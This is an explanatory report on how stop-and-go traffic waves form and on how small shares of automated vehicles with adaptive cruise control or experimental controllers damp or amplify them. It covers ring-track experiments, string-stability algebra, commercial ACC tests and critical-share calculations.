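# How small shares of automated agents change human systems: the evidence from traffic waves and its use in forecasting

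## Stop-and-go waves and the question a forecaster faces

A stop-and-go wave is a band of slow or stopped traffic that travels backwards along a road while cars pass through it. To drivers, it is a jam with no visible cause. They brake, crawl for a while and speed up again without passing an accident or roadworks. Such waves appear on busy motorways worldwide. He and Wu (2025) report in *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* that the waves move backwards at 10 to 20 km/h and that some travel as far as 50 km. At those speeds, a wave takes two and a half to five hours to travel 50 km, so a driver may brake in the evening because of something that happened far down the road in mid-afternoon.

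The waves are also numerous. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves*, wrote software to find them in 47 hours of camera recordings from a 6.75 km stretch of Interstate 24 in the United States. They defined a wave as any connected patch of road and time in which speed fell below a threshold. With the threshold at 15 mph (24 km/h), one lane had 61 waves on 22 November 2022 and 105 a week later, when traffic was slower overall. The edge where cars began to brake generally moved backwards faster than the edge where they sped up again, so the waves widened as they travelled.

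Traffic waves have become a test case for what happens to a human system when software replaces a few of the people in it. Traffic works well for this because each driver responds mainly to the driver ahead, and because researchers can add a software-driven car and measure the result.

### How a wave forms

Suppose a driver in a dense line of cars slows from 30 to 25 km/h. According to *Traffic jams* (Orosz, Wilson and Stépán, 2010), the driver behind takes 0.5 to 1.5 seconds to notice the change and begin to react, and the car then needs more time to slow down. Until it slows, it gets about 1.4 metres closer to the car ahead every second.

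Some of that loss does no harm, because people accept a shorter distance at lower speed. Drivers like to keep a time gap (the distance to the car ahead divided by their own speed) of one to two seconds. At a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a driver doing 25 km/h wants about 2 metres less room than one doing 30 km/h. But if the total delay is longer than the time gap, the car has lost more room than that, and its driver has to drop below 25 km/h to regain it. The next driver then faces a bigger slowdown than the first one did and may have to brake harder, and far enough back in the line somebody stops. This arithmetic is simplified, but it shows that the margin is narrow, because human delays and time gaps are about the same size.

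The wave moves backward because the queue empties from the front while other cars join at the rear. Each time the front car pulls away, the front of the queue shifts back by one car length plus one standstill gap, and the next car follows a moment later. In a common simplified model that Orosz and colleagues describe, the wave's speed is that distance divided by the time gap. A 5-metre car, a 2-metre standstill gap and a time gap of 1.6 seconds give about 16 km/h, well within the range measured on real roads.

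Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2014) measured this growth car by car in *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following*. They sent a platoon (a single-lane line) of 25 cars, each with satellite positioning, along a 3.2 km stretch of suburban road in Hefei, China, with no other traffic. The lead driver held a steady speed and the others drove as they normally would, without overtaking. Speeds varied more towards the back of the platoon, and in most conditions the rear cars' speeds varied by over 20 km/h. When the leader drove at about 15 km/h, some cars near the end occasionally stopped completely.

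The same experiment raised a doubt about the standard explanation. In traditional models, a driver has one preferred distance for each speed, and waves arise because steady flow is unstable, so tiny deviations grow. But Jiang and colleagues found that one car travelling at around 41 km/h let its distance to the car ahead vary between 15 and 40 metres. In four traditional models, speed variation also grew faster and faster down the line of cars, while the real variation levelled off. When the modellers let each driver's preferred distance change at random, the pattern of growth matched the experiment. *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics* (2025) reviews models with and without randomness, and the question is still open. The answer matters in practice because, if waves come largely from the constant small inconsistencies of human driving, the people behind a perfectly smooth car will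 start making a new wave straight away.

### Twenty-two cars on a circle

On an ordinary road, it is hard to show that a jam had no outside cause, because there is always a ramp or a hill somewhere ahead. Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008), in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, avoided this problem by using a flat circular track 230 metres around. They put 22 cars on it, evenly spaced and all moving at about 30 km/h, and told the drivers to follow the car in front safely and try to keep to the cruising speed.

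For a while the cars circulated smoothly. Then small differences in spacing appeared and grew, until several cars had to stop for a moment. A picture taken three minutes after the first shows a jam of five cars. Cars outside the jam were moving at about 40 km/h, while the jam itself moved backwards round the circle at roughly 20 km/h, the speed of jams on real highways. A run with 23 cars gave the same result.

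The team's mathematical model predicted a critical density, a number of cars per metre of road above which smooth flow cannot last, and they chose the number of cars to put the track just above it. The experiment therefore shows that a jam can form by itself in crowded conditions, but not how often that happens. Sugiyama and colleagues also acknowledge that the tight circle made driving awkward.

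In December 2009 the group ran a larger experiment to find the critical density, using a circle 314 metres around in the Nagoya Dome, an indoor baseball stadium. *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013) describes 19 sessions with between 10 and 40 cars, all of the same model, which 52 college students took turns to drive. Traffic flowed with 25 cars or fewer, and jams appeared with 28 or more, a difference of less than 1.5 metres of road per car. That puts the critical density between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre, just below the earlier circle's density of 0.096.

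Japanese expressways jam at about 0.025 cars per metre, a much lower density than in the stadium. Tadaki and colleagues attribute the difference to speed, because free-flowing cars on the expressway go three times as fast and need about three times the room.

Their estimate rests mostly on the second day. On the first day the students drove extremely cautiously, and speeds did not become more uneven as the researchers added cars, so they kept only that day's warm-up sessions in the analysis. Leaving out awkward data after the fact weakens the estimate somewhat. But the discarded sessions may be as interesting to a forecaster as the ones kept, because the track and the cars were the same on both days and a change in how people drove was enough to change the traffic.

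Near the critical density, the same number of cars could produce different outcomes. *Characterizing and distinguishing free and jammed traffic flows* (Tadaki et al., 2016) uses the stadium recordings to compare two sessions with 28 cars each. In one, a jam dissolved and a new one formed later. In the other, traffic looked free throughout, and a jam that began to emerge never fully developed. In a session with 34 cars, an early jam started to break up after 220 seconds, traffic ran almost smoothly for about five minutes, and then a clear jam returned. During the smooth spell, the speeds of cars some distance apart still varied together, a sign of weak jams too faint to see.

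Physicists call a state metastable when it survives small disturbances but gives way to large ones. Orosz and colleagues found such a state in a mathematical model of 33 cars. Over a range of densities, traffic could either flow smoothly or carry a persistent wave, and a big enough tap on the brakes turned smooth flow into a wave. Longer reaction times widened that range. Five minutes of smooth flow on such a road are therefore poor evidence that a wave won't form.

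The jam on the circle is an example of emergent behaviour, a group pattern that no member intends and that arises from how members respond to one another. Every driver was trying to keep moving at 30 km/h. The jam moved backwards through the forward-moving cars and stayed the same size as cars entered and left it. Studying one driver alone on an empty track would not have revealed it. Because the pattern comes from the members' responses, a few members who respond differently might change it for everyone. A later experiment on a similar circle removed a wave with a single automated car.

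### Do jams on real roads need a bottleneck?

A bottleneck is a place where the road can carry fewer cars than elsewhere, such as a busy on-ramp, a lost lane, a steep hill or the scene of an accident. Jiang and colleagues report that some traffic engineers think every jam has a bottleneck, and that a "phantom" jam is just one whose cause nobody has looked far enough to find.

Evidence from German roads supports them. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing (2010), in *Three-phase traffic theory and two-phase models with a fundamental diagram*, cite a study of about 400 congestion patterns on one motorway, the A5, that found no case clearly lacking a bottleneck. They also explain that drivers believe otherwise because the wave has travelled back from the bottleneck, so drivers meet it on an open stretch, possibly a long way before the bottleneck itself. *Empirical Features of Spontaneous and Induced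 Traffic Breakdowns in Free Flow* (2015) reports detector data from German freeways between 1996 and 2014. In most of that data, free flow broke down when a cluster with more slow vehicles than usual reached a bottleneck where speeds were already disturbed. The cluster was travelling forwards at about 85 to 88 km/h and had not itself been a jam.

Sugiyama and colleagues reply that the bottleneck is "only a trigger". It squeezes cars together until they pass the critical density, and the instability then produces the jam. On a circular track, the experimenter can set the density directly, and a jam forms without any bottleneck. The review *Statistical Physics of Vehicular Traffic and Some Related Systems* also treats a series of aerial photographs of a multi-lane highway as direct proof that jams form spontaneously. The photographs are less convincing than the circle experiment because, if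 Treiber and colleagues are right about how far waves travel, the bottleneck could easily have been outside the picture.

Much of this seems to be a disagreement about the word "cause". The circle shows that a jam can form without a bottleneck, while the German data suggest that motorway jams usually involve one. Ji and colleagues describe a consensus that waves can start with or without an explicit disturbance, but they consider the road data still too limited to establish statistically what starts them.

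For forecasting the effect of automated cars, how a wave grows matters more than how it starts. Treiber and colleagues note that at bottlenecks of moderate strength, swings in speed tend to grow as they travel back through the traffic. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025) likewise finds, from recorded vehicle paths, that waves form mostly among cars in the same lane, even where a sudden lane change may have set them off. That growth depends on how each car follows the one ahead, which automation can change. Automated cars cannot restore a missing lane, however, so a forecast that credits smoother driving with curing all congestion confuses stop-and-go waves with the queue behind a bottleneck.

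### Which automated vehicles, and how many

Here, an automated vehicle is one in which software sets the speed. A person may still steer, as in most of the experiments. Three quite different kinds of vehicle fit this definition.

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a commercial system that adjusts a car's speed to keep a chosen gap to the car ahead. It is a form of driver assistance, and the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) stresses that drivers using such systems generally have much the same responsibilities as drivers without them. Carmakers design ACC for the individual customer's comfort and safety, and in some tests it has amplified stop-and-go waves. Experimental speed controllers do a similar job, but researchers design their rules with the traffic behind in mind. Driverless taxis do all the driving with no human backup,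 so software chooses lanes and routes as well as speed.

ACC is by far the most common of them. *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), from the American research organisation MITRE, used records from nine carmakers with about 80% of the US market. Collision Repair Mag reports its figure for ACC as 68% of new cars in model year 2023. The share among all cars on the road should be lower, since the average American passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old. The National Safety Council cites a May 2025 forecast from the Highway Loss Data Institute that 24% of registered vehicles will have ACC with lane centring by 2029. This excludes cars with ACC alone, so the total share with ACC should be higher. Worldwide, Counterpoint Research's *Global ADAS Penetration to Reach 94 Percent by 2035* (2026) puts driver assistance and autonomous vehicles together at 66% in 2025,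 but that category is too broad to give a useful estimate for ACC.

Experimental controllers run in research vehicles and are almost absent from traffic outside trials. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers but are still a tiny part of the world's traffic. Counterpoint Research expects that until 2030 they will lead the early adoption of cars that can drive without human backup, and that privately owned ones will follow as costs fall.

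A forecaster needs to know what share of the vehicles on a given stretch of road at a given time are automated, and none of these percentages measures quite that. A car with ACC counts as automated only while the system is on. If a quarter of cars had ACC and their drivers used it half the time, the share would be about 12%.

### The forecasting question

If software replaces a few per cent of the members of a human system, does the collective pattern weaken, grow or stay the same? Automating 5% of the cars on a road won't necessarily bring 5% of the benefit. In the stadium experiment, traffic flowed without jams as the number of cars rose from 10 to 25, but adding three more, an increase of 12%, caused jams. A small share of automated cars could therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how they respond to the car ahead and how close the traffic already is to its critical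 density.

Traffic researchers first measure how one automated vehicle responds to a disturbance. They calculate what share of such vehicles would be enough to stop waves growing, and test the answer on a closed track and then on an open highway. A forecaster then has to account for how drivers and owners react to the new cars, and check whether other human systems follow the same pattern, before asking how much of the method applies to partly deployed AI.

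## Measuring how one automated vehicle responds to a disturbance

A vehicle's gain is the size of its speed disturbance divided by the size of the disturbance in the vehicle ahead. If a car slows by 10 km/h and then recovers, and the car behind it slows by 11 km/h, the second car has a gain of 1.1. Gain varies with frequency, or how quickly the disturbance comes and goes. In a line of identical cars, each car multiplies the disturbance by the same gain, so a gain of 1.1 more than doubles it after eight cars and a gain of 0.9 more than halves it after seven. A line is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass from car to car, which for identical cars means a gain of at most 1 at every frequency.

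Researchers need only two cars to estimate a gain. The lead car drives a planned pattern of speeds, the other follows under software control, and satellite receivers record the motion of both. Because carmakers keep their software secret, researchers usually fit a simple rule to the recorded motion and analyse that rule instead of the software.

### From a following rule to a gain

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, used a rule with two parts:

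acceleration = k₁ × (gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

The desired gap is a fixed standstill distance plus t times the car's own speed, where t is the time gap in seconds. The number k₁ sets how strongly the car responds to an error in its gap, and k₂ sets how strongly it responds to a difference in speed from the car ahead. With k₁ at 0.2, for example, a car that is 10 metres too far back accelerates at 2 metres per second squared.

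To find the gain, write u for the speed of the car ahead and v for the follower's speed, with a dash for each rate of change. The gap grows at the rate u − v, so taking the rate of change of the whole rule gives

v″ = k₁(u − v − t·v′) + k₂(u′ − v′)

or, with the follower's terms on the left,

v″ + (k₁t + k₂)v′ + k₁v = k₁u + k₂u′

The standstill distance has dropped out, so it has no effect on stability.

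Now let the car ahead speed up and slow down smoothly around a steady speed, at a frequency of ω radians per second (one full cycle takes 2π/ω seconds). The follower settles into a wave of the same frequency, and only its size and timing differ. Taking a rate of change multiplies the size of a wave by ω and shifts it by a quarter of a cycle. Two waves a quarter-cycle apart combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle. Two such shifts turn a wave upside down, so the v″ term subtracts from the k₁v term. Dividing the size of the follower's wave by the size of the leader's and squaring gives

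gain² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / [(k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁t + k₂)²ω²]

The gain is at most 1 when the bottom of this fraction is at least as large as the top. Subtracting one from the other leaves

ω² × (ω² + k₁²t² + 2k₁k₂t − 2k₁) ≥ 0

The bracket is smallest for very slow disturbances, where ω is close to zero. If it is not negative there, it is not negative anywhere. Dropping the ω² inside the bracket and dividing by k₁ gives the condition for string stability:

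k₁t² + 2k₂t ≥ 2

*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) gives a more general condition that covers other following rules and reduces to this one for the rule used here. A longer time gap, a stronger correction of the gap and a stronger response to the leader's speed all increase the left side.

With k₁ = 0.2, k₂ = 0.2 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the left side is 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05. This is well below 2, so a line of these cars is unstable. Any disturbance with a cycle longer than about 14 seconds grows. The gain is highest, at about 1.12 per car, for a cycle of about 21 seconds, and seven such cars in a row multiply that disturbance by about 2.2.

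Raising k₂ from 0.2 to 0.52 would fix this, and so would lengthening the time gap to 2.3 seconds, slightly above the range of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds that Korbmacher and colleagues quote from the international standard for ACC.

An engineer who tested the car behind a leader holding a steady speed would see none of this. After a small disturbance, the car in the example returns to its proper gap and stays there, which is called local stability. Korbmacher and colleagues show that for this kind of rule, local stability requires only that the car speed up when its gap is too long and slow down when its own speed is too high. A locally stable car can therefore still make waves worse in a line of traffic.

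### What sensor delay adds

Sensors take time to measure the car ahead, and software takes more time to filter out noise. In the full version of their rule, Gunter and colleagues therefore let the gap and the leader's speed arrive τ seconds late, while the car's own speed arrives at once. Repeating the algebra for slow disturbances changes the condition to

k₁t(t − 2τ) + 2k₂(t − τ) ≥ 2

A half-second delay cuts the left side of the example from 1.05 to 0.55 and raises the peak gain from 1.12 to about 1.34. With that gain, seven cars multiply the disturbance by more than 7 instead of by 2.2.

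If the delay is as long as the time gap, the left side is negative and no choice of k₁ and k₂ can make the line stable. Human drivers face the same limit when their total delay exceeds their time gap. The delayed condition is necessary for stability but not sufficient, because delay can let some faster disturbances grow even when the slow ones do not.

### Seven car models from 2018

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two carmakers, ranging from a compact hatchback to a full-size SUV, and recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving. In each two-car test, the leader used ordinary cruise control to follow one of four speed patterns. In two patterns, the speed rose and fell in steps, at low and high speeds, to show how the follower behaved when conditions were steady. The third alternated between two speeds, holding each for at least 30 seconds. The fourth had sudden five-second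 dips of 6 to 20 mph.

The team fitted the delayed rule to each model twice, at the shortest and the longest gap its driver could select. All 14 fits were string unstable. The fitted time gaps ran from 0.54 to 1.13 seconds at the shortest setting and from 1.73 to 2.05 seconds at the longest.

None of the seven models came close to passing. With delay ignored, the left side of the simple condition is between 0.30 and 0.89 for the fitted values, but it needs to be 2. At the shortest setting, two of the models had a fitted delay longer than their time gap, so retuning k₁ and k₂ alone could not have made them pass.

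A second experiment did not rely on the fitted rule. Seven cars of one model followed a computer-controlled lead car at 50 mph (80 km/h), with ACC on at its shortest gap setting. The lead car slowed quickly to 44 mph. Each car behind it braked harder than the one in front, and the seventh dropped below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC worked, so the driver had to take over. The drop in speed grew from 6 mph to 25 mph, an average of about 23% per car. Korbmacher and colleagues give the final drop as 19 mph, but that is the increase. This experiment is the strongest evidence that commercial ACC can amplify waves, although it covers only one model at one gap setting.

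Previous work gave some reason to expect this result. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, cites tests of three ACC cars in 2003 that predicted "substantial overshoots" and a 2014 experiment in which a line of ACC cars was unstable.

### An unstable car can still calm a short line

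That earlier paper also reports tests of a 2015 luxury electric car. The car's ACC was string unstable at both its shortest and longest gap settings, but it behaved very differently at each. At the shortest gap, the gain peaked at about 1.15, for disturbances with a cycle of about 31 seconds. At the longest gap, it peaked at only about 1.05, for a cycle of about 100 seconds, and the car damped disturbances with cycles shorter than 53 seconds.

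Gunter and colleagues then simulated a line of 15 such cars behind a real recording of sudden braking. The disturbance grew from car to car at the shortest gap. At the longest gap, it shrank at first and began to grow again only in lines of more than about 30 cars. This is because a sudden dip in speed combines fast and slow disturbances. The long-gap cars removed the fast ones, which made up most of the dip, but the slow ones grew by up to 5% per car, which has a significant effect only over a long line.

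"String unstable" means that some disturbance will eventually grow in a long enough line of identical cars, not that the cars make traffic worse. Roads with a small share of automated cars seldom have 30 of them in a row, so the effect there depends on the gain at the frequencies of real waves. This was a simulation, however, and in the later test with seven real cars the disturbance grew immediately, though that test used a different car model at its shortest following setting.

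### Has the verdict changed?

The cars in these experiments are now eight to eleven years old. Carmakers have had years to improve the software, but there is little evidence that they have.

Korbmacher and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that ACC systems in commercial vehicles are not string stable. Their review includes a 2020 test of five cars from four manufacturers in Sweden and a 2021 test of ten cars in Hungary, both of which showed instability. In a third experiment, seven cars with ACC and lane-centring drove almost 500 km on public roads, and lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable to be safe when speeds fluctuated. The newest test of commercial ACC in the review dates from 2021, so the conclusion is based on older cars.

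The review also reports one important exception, an analysis of OpenACC (a public collection of car-following experiments) that found short gap settings led to instability while longer ones promoted stability. In the 2018 tests, by contrast, ACC was unstable even at the longest settings.

*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) is a much larger analysis, for which the researchers collected over ten million four-second recordings of one car following another. Some of the automated cars had commercial ACC, and others came from companies developing fully automated driving, including Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. The researchers fitted a widely used car-following model to each recording and calculated the gain from the fit.

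Most gains were close to 1. Even at 36 km/h, the slowest speed studied, nine in ten were below about 1.07. The share of fits with a gain above 1 at some frequency fell as speed rose, from 57 to 67% at 36 km/h to 27 to 53% at 72 km/h and 14 to 24% at 108 km/h. These ranges cover different pairings of human and automated cars. At the two higher speeds, automated followers amplified disturbances more often than human ones. Amplification mainly affected slow disturbances, with cycles of about a minute or more.

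Even slight amplification by each car can compound along a line of traffic. In calculations for lines of 100 cars at 36 km/h, where most cars were automated and tended to travel in groups, a disturbance grew by a factor of about 3.5 or more in the worst 5% of cases. The equivalent factor was about 1.4 at 72 km/h and stayed below about 1.05 at 108 km/h.

These results are milder than those of the 2018 tests, but the difference can't be credited to better software, because the datasets date from 2020 and 2021 and many of the cars are no newer than those in Korbmacher and colleagues' review. Lyu and colleagues also pool ACC cars with fully automated ones, so their figures do not give a separate gain for driverless taxis. Each fit uses only four seconds of driving, so the model has to extrapolate to waves that last a minute or longer.

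Elayan and Kontar (2025), in *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior*, studied 28 automated vehicles filmed from above at four junctions in Washington, D.C. They measured how strongly the first car behind an automated vehicle sped up and braked compared with the automated vehicle itself. Drivers following human-driven vehicles damped these changes slightly better than drivers following automated vehicles. The result describes the following drivers, not the automated vehicles. Elayan and Kontar suggest that people may find it harder to anticipate an automated car that hesitates or brakes abruptly near pedestrians. The sample was small and all the automated vehicles were turning left at traffic lights, so the study provides little evidence about motorways.

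*ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, tested driver-assistance systems in five 2024 models in heavy Los Angeles traffic, averaging 342 miles in each. A notable problem occurred every 3.2 miles on average, and drivers had to step in for 85% of these problems. The most common was a poor response to another car cutting in. AAA did not measure whether the cars damped or amplified disturbances, so the test does not show how stable the 2024 software is.

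The 2019 finding therefore still holds for the cars it covered, and no comparable test of newer cars has overturned it. For a forecast about ACC on the road today, the sensible starting assumption is a gain somewhat above 1 at short gap settings, with a wide range around it because the evidence is old.

### How human drivers compare

An ACC system that amplifies disturbances makes traffic worse only if it amplifies them more than the driver it replaces. Gunter and colleagues warned in both papers that they had not compared ACC with human drivers, and that commercial ACC might still do better.

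Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, argue that human drivers keep traffic more stable than adaptive cruise control (ACC) does. In a recording of 25 human-driven cars in Hefei, with the leader averaging about 39 km/h, no stop-and-go wave formed. In a matching simulation of ACC cars, small variations in the leader's speed grew into six separate waves.

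Adaptive cruise control keeps a nearly constant time gap, whereas human drivers vary theirs. Above roughly 24 km/h, the longest gaps that human drivers leave grow faster than speed does. Zhou and colleagues think this extra room lets drivers absorb a slowdown gradually instead of passing it on.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because only one side involved real cars. The ACC platoon was simulated from Gunter's fitted values for a single system. Its typical accelerations ranged from 3.2 to 8.5 metres per second squared across four scenarios, even though the simulation capped ordinary commands at 3. Braking at 8.5 is an emergency stop, and no carmaker would sell an ACC that drove like that. The main result, that ACC used 2.7 to 5.0 times as much fuel, is affected by these unrealistic accelerations, and Zhou and colleagues say the fuel figures are not general predictions.

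The data on human drivers also come from a single selected run. Jiang and colleagues' drivers amplified disturbances down the line in the same city, and Korbmacher and colleagues cite several other experiments in which human drivers were string unstable. Not seeing a wave does not prove that every gain was below 1.

Lyu and colleagues offer a fairer comparison because they fitted the same model to human drivers and automated cars. In their data, both amplify slow disturbances in slow traffic, and people do so less often at higher speeds. The difference between the two is much smaller than in the Hefei comparison. Forecasting what happens when ACC replaces human drivers depends on this difference, which researchers have measured far less carefully than the gain of ACC by itself.

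### Why carmakers sell cars that amplify waves

Automated cars can follow at short gaps, but they react slowly. In the Swedish test of 2020, the cars took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond, longer than a human driver takes to begin reacting. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the slow response to comfort. A car that copied every small change in the speed of the car ahead would be unpleasant to ride in, so manufacturers soften and delay the response. Filtering noisy sensor readings adds to the delay.

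Short gaps also leave less room for other drivers to cut in. When AAA tried longer settings before its test, so many drivers cut in that it chose the closest setting for four of its five cars. The fifth had a hands-free system fixed at the second-closest setting. If other cars keep filling the gap, a driver is likely to shorten it or turn the system off.

Longer gaps also reduce throughput, the number of vehicles passing a point per hour. Stabilising the example car by gap alone would mean lengthening its time gap from 1.5 to 2.3 seconds. With 5-metre cars, an 8-metre standstill gap and a speed of 90 km/h, that change would cut the throughput of a full lane by more than a quarter, from about 1,800 vehicles an hour to about 1,300.

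A short time gap, a soft response and a long delay are each reasonable choices for the person buying the car. Together they are close to the worst combination for the traffic behind, because each lowers the left side of the stability condition. Drivers further back have to brake harder as the disturbance grows, even though the buyer's own ride feels smooth.

Lyu and colleagues recommend better software, which could improve the response to the leader's speed without lengthening the gap. Another remedy is to let cars exchange data by radio, which removes much of the delay. In a 2014 experiment that Korbmacher and colleagues describe, four cars were string unstable with ordinary ACC but string stable with a connected version. But connected systems need other cars to carry compatible radios, and according to the review, their widespread use in the near future is uncertain.

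### How the measurement goes wrong

A fitted rule can match the recorded motion of one car and still predict the wrong behaviour for a line of cars. When Gunter and colleagues simulated their platoon experiment, the last car slowed to just under 34 mph. In the real experiment it slowed to below 25 mph, so the rule had underestimated the instability.

One possible reason is that the fitting procedure did not allow delays of more than one second. Three of the 14 fits ended within a hundredth of a second of that limit, which suggests that the true delays may have been longer. The rule also assumes that a vehicle speeds up in the same way as it slows down. The hybrid in the test braked well but accelerated weakly, and in the dip test the gap predicted by its fitted rule was wrong by up to 9.5 metres.

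A car's response also depends on its speed. Gunter and colleagues fitted their rule to driving between 49 and 55 mph, and did not test below 25 mph because four of the car models had no ACC at those speeds. Cars in stop-and-go waves travel below 25 mph much of the time. Lyu and colleagues found amplification most common at the lowest speed they studied, so a car that passes a test at motorway speed may still amplify disturbances in a jam.

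Short tests can miss slow waves. At its longest gap, the 2015 electric car had its highest gain for disturbances with a cycle of about 100 seconds. A researcher who tested it with only a few five-second dips in speed would have concluded that it damped waves. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend that stability tests include slow, repeated changes of speed, which require long recordings and long lines of cars.

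The gap setting can reverse the result for the same car. At a cycle of 31 seconds, the electric car amplified waves at its shortest gap and damped them at its longest, so two teams testing it at different settings could reach opposite conclusions. Drivers choose the setting and can change it during a journey. A forecaster who wants one gain for "cars with ACC" therefore needs to know which settings people use. A figure measured at the shortest gap will overstate the harm if many drivers choose a longer one.

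## Calculating what share is enough

Suppose the traffic in one lane consists of identical groups, each with an automated car at the front and n human drivers behind it. A disturbance passes down the group, and each car multiplies it by its gain. If the human drivers all have the same gain, the disturbance leaves the group no larger than it entered when

automated gain × (human gain)ⁿ ≤ 1

The condition must hold at every frequency, because waves grow at any frequency where it fails. The critical share is one car in n + 1, where n is the largest value the condition allows.

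The two examples that follow use made-up gains at a single frequency. They illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for real traffic.

If each human driver has a gain of 1.05 and each automated car a gain of 0.5, 14 human drivers multiply a disturbance by 1.05¹⁴, or 1.98, and one automated car then reduces it to 0.99 times its original size. A fifteenth human driver would raise that to 1.04. One automated car in 15, a share of about 6.7%, is therefore enough to keep the disturbance from growing.

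The same share of automated cars can stop waves or make them worse, depending on how those cars drive. When one car in ten is automated, the nine human drivers together multiply a disturbance by 1.55. If the automated car has a gain of 0.6, the ten cars together multiply it by 0.93, so waves die out. If its gain is 1.2, they multiply it by 1.86, compared with 1.63 for ten human drivers, so waves grow faster than they would without automation. Over 100 cars, traffic with the 0.6 controller cuts a disturbance to about half its size, human drivers alone multiply it by about 130, and traffic with the 1.2 controller multiplies it by 500. Real disturbances cannot grow that much, because a car cannot go slower than a standstill, but growth this fast means that a barely noticeable change of speed ends with a car stopping.

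If the automated gain is above 1 but below the human gain, each automated car slows the growth of waves, but no share of them stops it, because even a line made up entirely of such cars would amplify them. The string-unstable ACC systems that Gunter and colleagues tested therefore have no critical share where human drivers also amplify slow disturbances.

The answer is very sensitive to both gains:

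| Human gain | Automated gain 0.3 | Automated gain 0.5 | Automated gain 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1 car in 61 | 1 car in 36 | 1 car in 12 |
| 1.05 | 1 car in 25 | 1 car in 15 | 1 car in 5 |
| 1.10 | 1 car in 13 | 1 car in 8 | 1 car in 3 |

Human gains of 1.02 and 1.10 are hard to tell apart in a short test, but their critical shares differ by a factor of four or more. Forecasters therefore have reason to doubt any single figure for the critical share that comes without a range for the human gain.

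A share below the critical one can still greatly reduce how much a disturbance grows. In a line of 90 human drivers with a gain of 1.05, a disturbance grows 81-fold. With three automated cars among the 90, each with a gain of 0.5, it grows about ninefold, and with six it shrinks slightly. Half the critical share thus removes almost nine-tenths of the growth. The critical share stops waves from growing in a line of any length, but real lines are finite, so a smaller share may be enough to keep waves small.

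The same multiplication works for a mixed fleet. Suppose that two cars in 20 have a gain of 0.6 and the other 18, driven by humans, have a gain of 1.05. The product is 0.87, so waves die out. If five of the human drivers then switch on an ACC system with a gain of 1.12, the product rises to 1.20 and waves grow again. A forecast that counts only the cars designed to smooth traffic could therefore predict that waves will die out when they will actually grow.

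### The limit on an open road

Molnár, Hopka and colleagues (2022) showed in *Virtual Rings on Highways* that on an open road, no automated car can compensate for an unlimited number of human drivers, however well it is designed. If human drivers are string unstable, their combined gain at some frequency rises without limit as their number, n, grows. The automated car's gain can be small, but it cannot be zero as long as the car responds at all to the vehicle ahead. For every design, some number of human drivers is therefore too many, and an arbitrarily small share of automated cars cannot make the traffic string stable.

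Better engineering only slowly increases the number of human drivers that one automated car can offset. If each driver has a gain of 1.05, a car with a gain of 0.1 can offset 47 drivers, a car with a gain of 0.01 can offset 94, and a car with a gain of 0.001 can offset 141. Each tenfold reduction in the car's gain adds about 47 drivers, because the disturbance grows exponentially along the line and the car can reduce it only once.

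In the paper's simulation, a lead vehicle brakes at 1 metre per second squared for ten seconds, then speeds up again. With every fourth car automated, the last car in the line slows about as much as the leader does. The human gain peaks at about 1.03, for a cycle of roughly 11 seconds, with the values that Molnár and colleagues used in their stability analysis, and the automated car's gain at that frequency is about 0.91. One automated car therefore almost exactly offsets three human drivers, which explains why the share is as high as 25%. Molnár and colleagues add that it is often hard to achieve stability at shares around or below 10% with cars that respond only to the traffic ahead.

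A radio link to the traffic behind lowered the required share. Molnár and colleagues had one automated car respond to both the vehicle ahead and the speed of a human-driven car ten places behind. One automated car in 12 was then enough for every follower to brake less than the leader, although a second car in the 12 also had to carry a radio. But this result covers only one braking event. When they analyzed all frequencies, with a moderate response to the gap, no setting they examined was string stable once four human drivers followed the automated car.

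### Why one car can be enough on a ring

In *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Wang and Li (2018) proved that one automated vehicle can always stabilise the traffic on a single-lane ring, however many human drivers are on it.

The proof treats a small disturbance as a sum of wave patterns, with one wave around the ring, two waves, three waves and so on. Each pattern develops independently of the others, but the automated car's acceleration affects all of them at once. The only quantity the car can never control is the sum of all the spacings, which is harmless because it always equals the length of the ring. For one special combination of driver settings, the car also cannot control some of the other patterns, but those die out by themselves. There is therefore always a rule for the car's acceleration that makes every growing pattern shrink.

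Both results are correct because they concern different roads and different tests. On a ring, the cars behind the automated car are also the cars ahead of it. If it slows down, the effect travels round the ring and slows the car in front. Molnár and colleagues point out that on a straight road, a car that slows down drops further behind the car ahead, whose driver carries on as before.

On a ring, a wave also meets the automated car again on every lap, and the car can weaken it a little more each time. On an open road, each wave passes the car only once, and new ones keep arriving from ahead. The ring theorem therefore concerns whether a disturbance eventually dies away, while the open-road limit concerns whether it grows as it passes down the line of cars. A disturbance on a ring can eventually die away even if some drivers brake harder than the driver who started it.

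The theorem and the open-road limit also differ in what the automated car knows and can do. In the theorem, the car knows the spacing and speed of every vehicle on the ring and can choose any acceleration without delay. The open-road limit applies to a car that responds only to what is ahead. This difference also explains why the radio link helps, since it reconnects the car to the traffic behind it, an arrangement Molnár and colleagues call a virtual ring.

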